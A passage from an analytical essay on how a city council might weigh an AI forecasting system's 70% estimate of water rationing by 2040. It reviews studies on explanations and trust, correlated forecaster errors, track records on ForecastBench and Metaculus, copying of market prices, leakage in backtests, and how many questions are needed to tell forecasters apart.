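This only partly carries over to the council. The researchers had instructed the models to persuade, whereas a forecasting system may only have instructions to explain its number. The topics were policies, and the debaters had picked ones they expected to argue well. The shift that the AI had produced also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the team could survey again five to ten months later, but the council votes sooner than that, in six weeks.

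A councillor could test how much weight to give the rationale by asking the system to argue just as strongly for a 30% chance of rationing. If she finds the second argument as convincing as the first, how convincing the first one sounded was no reason to believe it.

### Whether explanations expose wrong answers

An explanation would still be useful if it tended to look worse when the answer was wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on people who mostly could not check the answers themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight problems in maths, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the DeepSeek R1 model. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. Different groups saw different material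 alongside the answer:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer is correct | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, written reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The table supports this only weakly. People accepted wrong answers just as often with written reasoning as without it, and about four percentage points more often with one-sided arguments. Each group had 25 people, so each percentage in the last column comes from about 100 judgements. Groups of this size often differ by seven points by chance, and the paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons.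 Showing arguments on both sides looks promising, but the experiment needs to be repeated with more people.

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided argument ranked highest, with 83% finding it helpful, and the model's own written reasoning ranked lowest, with 56.5%. But a different model had written the one-sided argument after the answer already existed, so the explanation that most participants found helpful had played no part in producing the answer.

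Larger experiments also suggest that explanations make people follow AI advice more without making them better at spotting mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. A neutral explanation made people follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did, but none of the styles improved accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase occurred when the AI was wrong.

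*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change how often they overrode wrong advice (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). The paper counts this as an improvement in appropriate reliance, which it is in the sense that following good advice more often raises people's scores. But the paper also warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

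*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people judge when to rely on an AI's answers to questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. When people saw only the AI's answer, they corrected 27.5% of its mistakes. When they also saw an explanation written by a language model, they corrected 47.5% and agreed with more of the AI's right answers.

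The type of question may account for the difference. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. In Goldman's terms, the premises are exoteric. Nobody can do that with a prediction that a particular student will fail, because the facts shown don't settle whether the student will. The council's report consists mostly of predictions like this. Its explanation can help the councillors catch a wrong population figure or a misread planning rule, but it won't help them much in judging what the report says about evaporation.

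Citations could in principle make more of an argument checkable. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that some studies have found that explanations with links to sources reduce reliance on wrong answers, although few people open the links. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the broader literature on explanations and reliance has produced conflicting results. The time needed to read the sources helps explain why people don't open the links. In one case described below, a system took five minutes to produce a forecast with 212 sources, which would take almost 18 hours to read at five minutes each.

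### When agreement counts

That forecast appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026. Its author asked FutureSearch, a commercial AI forecaster, how likely the rate of respiratory infections in the United States was to halve by 2040, given a new philanthropic project to end them. The answer was 7% and cost $8. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%. The author then asked a human superforecaster, someone selected for unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. She said 5–10%, depending on how one read the question.

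Nobody can check these numbers until 2040, so most of the evidence for them is that the three forecasters agree. The strength of that evidence depends on how they came to agree.

Goldman makes the point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Like the ten city engineers who all copy one system, a thousand followers add nothing to what he says, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is. To see why, take two forecasters, X and Y, who both warn that something will happen. By Bayes' rule, the strength of their joint warning is

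P(X warns | true) / P(X warns | false) × P(Y warns | X warns, true) / P(Y warns | X warns, false)

The first fraction is the strength of X's warning alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y is just as likely to go along with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second fraction is 1 and Y adds nothing. This is true even if Y goes along with X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same in both cases. Y's agreement is valuable only if Y would sometimes have caught X's mistake, either by working separately or by examining X's reasons critically.

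Suppose a system warns of water rationing in 80% of the cities that go on to ration and in 20% of those that don't. A councillor who starts at 30% and hears one warning should move to 63%. If a second, equally good system warns too, the result depends on how the two are related:

| The second system | What its warning multiplies the odds by | Probability of rationing |
|---|---|---|
| works independently | 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 | 87% |
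| copies the first in three cases out of four | 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19 | 67% |
| always copies the first | 1 / 1 = 1 | 63% |

In the middle row, the second system warns with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.95 if the city will ration and 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80 if it won't. In this example, a second warning from a system that mostly repeats the first raises the probability of rationing by four percentage points, while an independent one would raise it by 24.

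Asking more systems helps little when their errors are strongly correlated. If the errors of *n* equally good forecasters all correlate with one another at *r*, averaging their forecasts is about as good as averaging those of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.8, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that figure above 1.25.

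AI forecasters can come to share errors in many ways without copying one another. As Astral Codex Ten explains, an AI superforecaster is usually an ordinary frontier model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Two vendors may therefore be selling the same model with different instructions, and both will search the same web.

In *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning bots for a forecasting tournament. The organisers supplied a default template that fetched news from one service, told the model to act as a professional forecaster, and combined several forecasts into one. Builders could change all of this, but many kept some way of combining forecasts. Several had also started their bots from the average forecast of the tournament platform's human users, until the organisers disabled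 this, partly so that the bots would face questions with no available consensus. Others started from the odds on prediction markets. Bots posted their forecasts and reasons publicly, and at least one builder took ideas from rival bots.

If a bot starts from the market's number and ends up near it, the match doesn't independently confirm the forecast. AI forecasts can also influence human ones. One builder said they had begun to affect the human average, so he no longer considered it a reliable standard for testing his bot.

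The agreement between 7% and 8.8% on respiratory infections is therefore weak evidence that either number is right. The post doesn't say which models the two companies used, but both systems will have found the same well-known facts, such as that more than 200 viruses cause colds. The human superforecaster is a more independent source, although she presumably read some of the same material. Much disagreement was also unlikely on this question, because anyone who hears that nobody has managed to vaccinate against the common cold will probably give a low number.

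The agreement does help to rule out one-off mistakes. Builders told Dhawka and colleagues about a bot that got the current date wrong and another that gave a past stock price as the answer to a question about a future one. A second system is unlikely to make the same mistake, so for $8 the council could check whether its 70% came from an error of this kind, though not whether all such systems misjudge rivers.

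In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle behind Goldman's guru example is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can add evidence about a guru in at least one case, when the novice doesn't know how good he is and they chose him after comparing several gurus' records. Likewise, if twenty water companies each tested five forecasting systems and all picked the same one, a council would have good reason to think better of that system. But the council should count the twenty tests as evidence, not the twenty forecasts the companies later got from the system.

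People can compare forecasts from sources that work in different ways. Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows forecasts from its expert survey, from users of the forecasting site Metaculus and from three AI systems, with the AI systems' reasons. Political experts are likely to make different mistakes from a language model that searches the web, so agreement between the experts and a model would be stronger evidence for a forecast than agreement between two of the models.

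Even there, a reader has to be careful. The experts forecast only six of the events. One AI system, Mantic, made its forecasts on 16 June, while the experts could answer until 27 July and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August. A gap between Mantic and the experts may reflect up to six weeks of extra news rather than a difference in judgement. Bright Line Watch also reports some expert forecasts both as stated and after a correction for pessimism, and an AI forecast could be close to one version and far from the other.

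A panel of AI advisers can also look more varied than it is. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested how people respond to advice from several AIs, using a set of decision trees as the advisers. GPT-4o turned the main factors behind each tree's prediction into a short explanation, so the same language model wrote the explanations for every adviser a participant saw.

### Who appraises the forecaster

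Goldman treats degrees, licences and ratings as another form of agreement. The people who award them check that candidates have mastered the methods and facts they themselves accept, so any flaws in the field also affect its credentials. But he also thinks credentials can help laypeople extend their trust. Once laypeople have seen a few experts get impressive results, they can reasonably infer that the people those experts train are good as well.

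The same inference is risky from one version of an AI system to the next. One of the builders in Dhawka and colleagues' study changed the instructions for combining several forecasts into a consensus. The bot then began making a new forecast at that step, without the research, and did much worse than the forecasts it was supposed to combine. On another occasion, a bug replaced part of his instructions with the wrong text. The model still answered, and nothing in the answer showed that there was a fault. The council should therefore ask whether its 70% came from the same version that someone appraised.

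The builders interviewed were all prize-winners and would seem best placed to appraise their own bots, but most did so by reading the output and seeing whether it looked sensible. One called this "vibes-based". Only two described testing their bots on past questions. Such tests are unreliable because the bot can find the outcome while searching the web, sometimes in an updated version of an old article. They are also expensive for a hobbyist. One builder estimated that a rigorous test would cost $100, at about $1 a question, and he would need another after each significant change. A company can afford more tests, but it has the same trouble keeping its bot from finding the answers.

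An outside appraiser could avoid that trouble by asking the system about events that haven't happened yet and scoring its answers once the outcomes are known. For AI systems, such a track record is most of what a good appraisal could add to the builder's word. A hydrologist's degree, by contrast, gives the council some reason to trust her forecasts even if nobody has ever scored them.

### Who gains from the answer

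Information about experts' interests is often the easiest kind for a novice to get. Goldman cites a review of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may mostly fund studies of drugs they expect to do well, so the gap doesn't prove that their researchers were dishonest. But the novice doesn't need to know the reason for the gap to follow Goldman's advice. If only one of two experts has a clear bias, and she has nothing else to go on, she should put more trust in the other.

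An AI system's lack of a financial stake is a reason for people to be more careful, because the interests to worry about belong to whoever chooses the model, writes its instructions, supplies its data and decides which reports to release. The system earns nothing if the city builds a reservoir, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI forecasters may partly escape the suspicion of bias that human forecasters face, adding that they aren't after the user's money. In the persuasion experiments, the same models argued for whatever position the researchers gave them. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend more on the people who build and deploy it.

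One founder told the blog post's author that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, and another said his was beating the stock market by 25%. The author believes them, and they may well be right. But both men have a product to sell, so a reader who has only their word should discount it, as she would a drug company's claims about its own drug.

Bias is harder to handle when a whole field shares it. Goldman points out that a research community may habitually overstate its results to outsiders to attract funding, in which case agreement within the community and credentials from it carry the same bias. AI systems raise a similar problem if many use one company's model. A council that consults three vendors may guard against the interests of any one vendor, but all three forecasts could still reflect the model developer's choices.

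AI forecasts are cheap, which helps a little here. A residents' association that opposes the reservoir can put the same question, in its own words, to a system it chooses. If the association also gets about 70%, the vendor's wording and choice of which report to show are less likely to explain the number. A later section discusses how far a forecaster with a stake in the outcome can mislead people while keeping a good record.

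### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists often measure the influence of advice by how far people move towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The councillor started at 30%, received advice of 70% and ended at 62%, so her weight was 32/40, or 0.8. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely.

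Two older findings seem to conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people became less willing to rely on a statistical model after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it do better than a human. People seemed to lose confidence more quickly in the model than in a person after seeing each make mistakes. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The effect was weaker when people chose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Experienced professionals gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made the professionals less accurate.

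The findings are compatible, because the participants in the second set of studies mostly hadn't seen the algorithm fail. If the findings hold for present-day AI forecasters, a council may give a new system too much weight before anyone has seen it make an error and too little afterwards. A vendor that publishes all its errors could then lose the contract to one that publishes none.

The weight of advice measures how much people rely on advice, but not whether they rely on the right advice, a limitation that Palod and colleagues mention, citing earlier work. A councillor who gives every forecast a weight of 0.8 gets the same score whether the forecasts are excellent or worthless. To detect over-reliance and under-reliance, researchers have to look at good and bad advice separately, as they did in the experiments on explanations.

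People also adjust how much weight they give a forecast after they see it. The Astral Codex Ten blogger asked the same two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. His own movement has put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty, and he decided that AI forecasters were probably not good at this kind of question. He argued that AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. But he had been content with the systems' answer to the question about respiratory infections, which also concerned an unusual project and a distant date. He acknowledges that it is "a bad look" to reject the systems the first time they really challenge his worldview.

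The councillors can guard against this by agreeing, before they open the report, how much to trust the system on a question about 2040. They might still change their minds if the number turns out to be absurd, but a councillor who had agreed to a weight of 0.8 would have to explain why a forecast of 70% made her lower it to 0.2.

### When human judgement improves an AI's answer

One might hope that a person with an AI adviser will do better than either alone. The LSAT experiment shows both how this can happen and how it can fail. The rates that *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions:

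| Shown to participants | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| The answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer with an AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In the first three conditions, people would have done better by copying the AI every time. The mistakes they corrected didn't make up for the right answers they rejected. In the last condition, they beat the AI by 12.5 points.

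The same skill can help with a weak system and do harm with a strong one. Suppose the AI is right with probability *c*, and a person agrees with a share *a* of its right answers and corrects a share *r* of its wrong ones. Her accuracy is *ca* + (1 − *c*)*r*, so she improves on the AI only if

(1 − *c*) × *r* > *c* × (1 − *a*)

The left side is what she gains by correcting the AI's mistakes, and the right side is what she loses by rejecting its right answers. If the people in the last row (*a* = 89.2%, *r* = 47.5%) kept the same rates with an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would be right 85% of the time, five points worse than the AI. This is because a more accurate AI leaves them fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to wrongly reject. To match the AI, they would have to accept about 95% of its right answers while still catching almost half of its mistakes.

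In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, 320 participants used a mediocre AI that was right roughly 67–76% of the time, depending on the task and the style of explanation. The researchers told participants after each answer whether it was correct. Even so, only 86 did better than the AI. About 30% of those who saw a bare prediction or a neutral explanation beat it, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive explanation, though that difference could be due to chance.

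These people were making quick decisions about strangers, and forecasters with more time may do better. Dhawka and colleagues cite an earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues, which found that people forecast more accurately with an AI assistant than without one. The council also needs to know how a person with an assistant compares with the AI alone, because a person can forecast much better with an assistant and still do worse than the assistant would alone.

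The bot builders added human judgement at a different point, by building their own ideas about good forecasting into the system. Many of these additions didn't help. One builder had his bot produce 54 forecasts for a question, using six copies that worked through optimistic, middling and pessimistic scenarios. Another applied an elaborate correction to his bot's confidence scores. Both were among the less successful in the group. A builder who placed in the top five said that whenever he tried something fancy, the result was worse than leaving the model alone. Still, several strong bots did combine forecasts or check facts, and it's unclear from the interviews how they would have done without those steps. The study also included only builders who won a prize.

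Better information seemed to help. The same top-five builder described how his bot handled one question. It counted the entries on a web page, found that the page was last updated in 2022, and looked up the author, who had since changed jobs. The bot therefore rated another update very unlikely. This suggests that a councillor who wants to improve on the 70% should look for facts the system lacks, such as the planned closure of the paper mill, before adjusting the number by feel.

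Several builders checked their bots' reasoning mainly when a forecast looked strange or differed sharply from the human average. This is a sensible way to find blunders when time is limited, but it misses forecasts that are wrong in the same way as everybody else's, because those don't look strange. A council that investigates only surprising forecasts will miss the same errors.

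## What the track records of AI forecasters show

Goldman thought an expert's past record might be the best evidence a novice can get, and AI forecasters now have substantial track records. Two organisations run regular contests in which AI systems forecast future events, and both compare the systems with unusually good human forecasters. By late 2026 the best AI systems were roughly level with those people on questions that resolve within a few months, but the council's question resolves in fourteen years.

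### How the contests work

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to forecast better, runs a contest called ForecastBench. Every two weeks it gives AI systems a new set of 500 questions. Half are "market" questions, which it takes from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The other half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and so on. Epoch AI points out that a model can't have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them when the systems make their forecasts.

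Superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024, so they and today's AI systems have answered different questions. The institute tries to make the scores comparable by adjusting for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always matched the market would get zero. Suppose the market gives an event 60%, a forecaster gives it 70%, and it happens. The forecaster's squared error is 0.09 and the market's is 0.16, so the adjusted score is −0.07.

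Metaculus compares AI forecasters with people in its FutureEval contests. Developers enter bots to compete for prizes, and a team of ten hand-picked "Pros" answers some of the same questions without the bots seeing their forecasts. According to Metaculus, the spring 2026 contest had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus then compared the Pros' combined forecasts on those 99 with the combined forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. Choosing the bots by their results on separate questions avoided favoring those that had just been lucky on the 99.

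On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the Pros is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

If the Pros gave an event an 80% chance and it happened, the bots would score about −1.25 for a forecast of 79% and −20 for a forecast of 65.5%.

### How close the two sides are

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
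| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

The bots made no clear progress over the first four contests and then nearly caught up with the Pros. The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which also ranks the bots and the Pros individually. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

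The scores in the table are for a team of bots, but a council will probably buy one system. The best single bot in the spring scored −4.5 against the Pros' team, noticeably worse than the team of ten. Adding weak bots makes a team worse, and the combined forecast of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.1. So a council can't infer much about its own vendor from the news that AI has caught up with the best humans, and needs to know how that vendor's system scored.

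The parity claim for ForecastBench comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The institute tested the hypothesis that an AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

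A high p-value is weak evidence that two forecasters are equal, because a short test can miss a real difference. The institute was careful to say that the intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Metaculus's interval for the spring is more informative, because it shows that the Pros' true average lead was probably no larger than the difference between a forecast of 80% and one of 76%.

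The most widely reported result came from the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and bots. On 5 September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported, an AI system won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang says he built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

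This is weaker evidence than the contest against the Pros. A Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, and hundreds of people enter, so the winner is probably lucky as well as good. Liang's bot was also leading a separate AI-only contest at the time, which suggests that its result wasn't only luck. The people who enter aren't necessarily the best forecasters, and the scoring rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which favors a program that can check the news at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such contests to exhibition matches. Its author, who works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and he now thinks they are close.

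### Whether the comparison with superforecasters is fair

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* contains the most detailed objections to the July claim. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in whether the claim is true, but readers can assess its arguments without trusting it.

One objection is that the superforecasters' score still comes from one session in July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Human forecasters may have improved too, because many now use AI for research. In a study that Metaculus (2026) cites, an AI assistant raised people's accuracy by 24–28%. The institute concedes that its statistical method for comparing 2024 scores with current ones gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but doesn't seem to have published results by early December.

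The contest at Metaculus is the best reply, because its human forecasts are fresh. Good Judgment itself cited that contest in July because the Pros had won every season "by a large margin". Less than six weeks later, Metaculus published Wilson's (2026) spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have shown that teams do better than individuals. This is true, but the comparison also favors the humans in one way. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* points out that the human score is the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any particular member. The humans benefited from having their forecasts combined, even though they didn't talk to one another.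 Many AI systems get the same benefit by combining several forecasts internally. A team of superforecasters who debated a question for a week might still beat the best AI system, but neither contest has tested that.

Another complaint is that AI systems have an advantage on questions that mostly require looking things up. The institute agrees about dataset questions, so it treats market questions as the better test of judgement. But Good Judgment argues that many market questions also mostly require looking things up. The institute's examples include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which a forecaster can largely answer from a sports database.

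The Metaculus results fit this complaint to some extent. In the spring, the bots beat the Pros by 3.5 points on numeric questions, but lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice ones. Only 21 questions were numeric and nine were multiple-choice, and Metaculus advises against putting much weight on the differences.

Some superforecasters had expected an AI system to win early by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey in which one of them noted that the institute tests many AI systems every two weeks, so sooner or later one will pass the human score by chance. This is a good reason to discount whichever system is on top, but chance explains less when several systems from different companies come near the human score together, as they did in July.

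### How much of the score is the market's price

On ForecastBench's market questions, every forecaster sees the current market price, as the superforecasters did when they took part. A system could therefore do well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points to the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying would earn, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. ForecastBench publishes scores on an index where 50 is what someone gets by always saying 50%, and 100 is perfect. In August 2026 the scores on market questions were:

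| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| The institute's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models would have done better by copying the market price than by making their own forecasts, and this was common. Dominus tested 527 forecasters and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

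Dominus describes the 442 as doing worse than the price they were shown, which seems slightly too harsh. The calculation compares forecasts with the price on the day they were due, but the price in the prompt was ten days older and a little less accurate. Copying the price in the prompt would score about 0.008 worse on average than the newer price, so some of the 442 may have matched the price they saw. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 (75%) did no better than the older price.

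It's harder to say how many forecasters copied the market price. Half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so any sensible forecaster's numbers would correlate strongly with the market's even without copying. Still, only nine of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.99. Most forecasters departed from the price, and most of those that did were less accurate than the price.

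Some evidence suggests that AI systems can add information to a market price. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 prediction-market questions. The market was slightly more accurate than the system, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone. FutureSearch, which bets where its AI disagrees with the market, reported a 6% gain on $100,000 between June and September 2026. A system that only copied the price couldn't earn a profit, but a 6% gain over one summer could easily be luck.

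In a related test in July 2026, summarised by Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to its written reasons, relied heavily on market-based trackers. The superforecasters did better, according to Good Judgment. Before the September 2025 cut, their probability of a cut was 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s and the AI's was below 90%.

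The Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers about fourteen. It is also unclear whether 100% was the better forecast. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' certainty gave them a Brier score 0.0064 better than the market's. If there had been no cut, their score would have been 0.15 worse, enough to cancel 24 such gains. They would score better than the market on average only if events like this happen more than 96% of the time, and fourteen decisions are too few to establish that.

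The first row of the table matters most to the council, because no prediction market gives a price for water rationing in its city in 2040, so its vendor's system has no price to copy. The baseline models that scored 51.5 also couldn't search the news, so a commercial system should do much better. But the council should still ask for the system's record on questions where it had no market price.

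### Tests on questions that have already resolved

It takes months to build a record on future events, so developers often test their systems on past ones. A bot can find the outcome on the web even when its developer limits the search to older articles, because search engines misdate some pages. The outcome may also be in the model's training data, as the winner of the 2024 US election would be for a model that finished training in 2025. Alur and colleagues call the result foreknowledge bias, and other researchers call it leakage. Telling the model to ignore the outcome doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, which Metaculus cites, found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know the outcome.

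Even a little leakage matters when forecasters' scores are close. In 2025, Alur and colleagues claimed that their system was as good as superforecasters, based on Brier scores of 0.108 for the system and 0.111 for the superforecasters in two past rounds of ForecastBench. If a system exactly as good as the superforecasters happened to find the answers to three questions in every hundred, its score would fall from 0.111 to 0.97 × 0.111, or 0.108.

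Alur and colleagues looked for leaks and found them in 1.65% of search results. The share of questions affected could be higher, because a system runs many searches on each question, though not every leaked page gives away the answer. They also ran a live test on 64 open markets, where leakage is impossible, but said that 64 were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

Other claims have held up less well. Metaculus describes a system by Phan and colleagues that scored 0.093 on 177 past questions, against 0.095 for the human crowd (lower is better). Another researcher tried it on different questions and didn't get the same result. Its developers had also applied a statistical correction to the AI's forecasts but not to the crowd's. Without the correction, the AI scored 0.100, which is worse than the crowd.

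A developer can also spoil a test without any leak. AI companies repeatedly rerun their systems on the same past questions, changing the instructions to see what would have worked. This is a reasonable way to improve a system, but the final version's score on those questions will be too good, because the developer kept the instructions that happened to suit them. The council can avoid both problems by asking which forecasts the vendor made before the outcome was known, and whether anyone else holds a dated copy.

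### How many questions separate two forecasters

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions and one is truly better, by 0.01 on the Brier score. A forecaster would lose that much by being ten percentage points off on every question (0.1² = 0.01). A council would care about this difference.

To detect it, one takes the difference between the two squared errors on each question and averages these differences. Assume that they have a standard deviation of 0.1. With *n* questions, the average has a standard error of 0.1/√*n*. A test at the usual 5% level will detect the better forecaster 80% of the time if the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80%. So the test needs

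*n* = (2.8 × 0.1 / 0.01)² = 784

or about 780 resolved questions. Halving the difference quadruples the number:

| True difference in Brier score | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31 |
| 0.02 | 196 |
| 0.01 | 784 |
| 0.005 | 3,136 |

The standard deviation of 0.1 is only an assumption, and forecasters who mostly agree will have a smaller one. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason*, compared several automatic forecasting methods on 1,077 ForecastBench questions. The best method beat its closest simple rival by 0.003, with a 95% interval from 0.0062 better to 0.0005 worse, so even with that many questions Wang couldn't be confident that it was better. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.06, which would bring the 784 down to about 280.

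The same arithmetic explains why contests between humans and AI end in near-ties. The superforecasters' score on ForecastBench's market questions is based on the 57 that have resolved. Their lead over the market is 0.017, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.035. At Metaculus, confirming the Pros' lead would take about 1,650 questions if the true lead were 1.25 points, as it appeared to be in the spring. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than five years, and the bots will change in that time.

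All these figures also hold only if the questions are independent. Forty questions about oil prices in the same month provide much less evidence than forty independent questions, because one unexpected event can decide most of them.

If the council's vendor has 300 resolved questions, the council could reliably detect a difference of about 0.016. That is easily enough to show that a useful system beats a forecaster who always gives the base rate, since it should win by much more. It probably isn't enough to choose between two good vendors, so the council might as well pick the cheaper one or the one more open about its methods.

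### From a few months to fourteen years

People have started asking AI forecasters about the distant future. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes a livestream with the director of product at Metaculus where they asked Metaculus's new Autocast tool whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. The tool will give a number, but the contests provide very little evidence of how good that number is. A Metaculus Cup lasts four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

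Forecasts generally get worse the further ahead they are made. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This could mean an advantage of 240 days, which would hardly matter over the fourteen years to 2040, or an ability to see five times as far, which would matter a lot. The study doesn't show which applies to forecasts about 2040, and its forecasters were people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions one study of forecasts made 25 years ahead, also by people.

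A longer time horizon reduces accuracy more for some questions than for others. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain on a given day in 2040, but how often the river will run low over a decade depends on averages, which are steadier than daily weather. Whether the city rations water when the river is low depends on politics and infrastructure, and the fourteen-year gap probably does make that harder to forecast.

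Skill in one subject may not carry over to another either. Alur and colleagues note that this is true even of superforecasters. Wang's results show how much depends on where the questions come from. Here are the Brier scores of two of the methods, one that looks up how often similar changes happened in the past and one that combines the judgements of several simple automated agents:

| Source of questions | Number | Past changes | Combined agents |
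|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict data (ACLED) | 200 | 0.111 | 0.154 |
| US economic data (FRED) | 196 | 0.229 | 0.256 |
| Share prices (Yahoo Finance) | 192 | 0.251 | 0.249 |
| Prediction market (Polymarket) | 70 | 0.021 | 0.017 |

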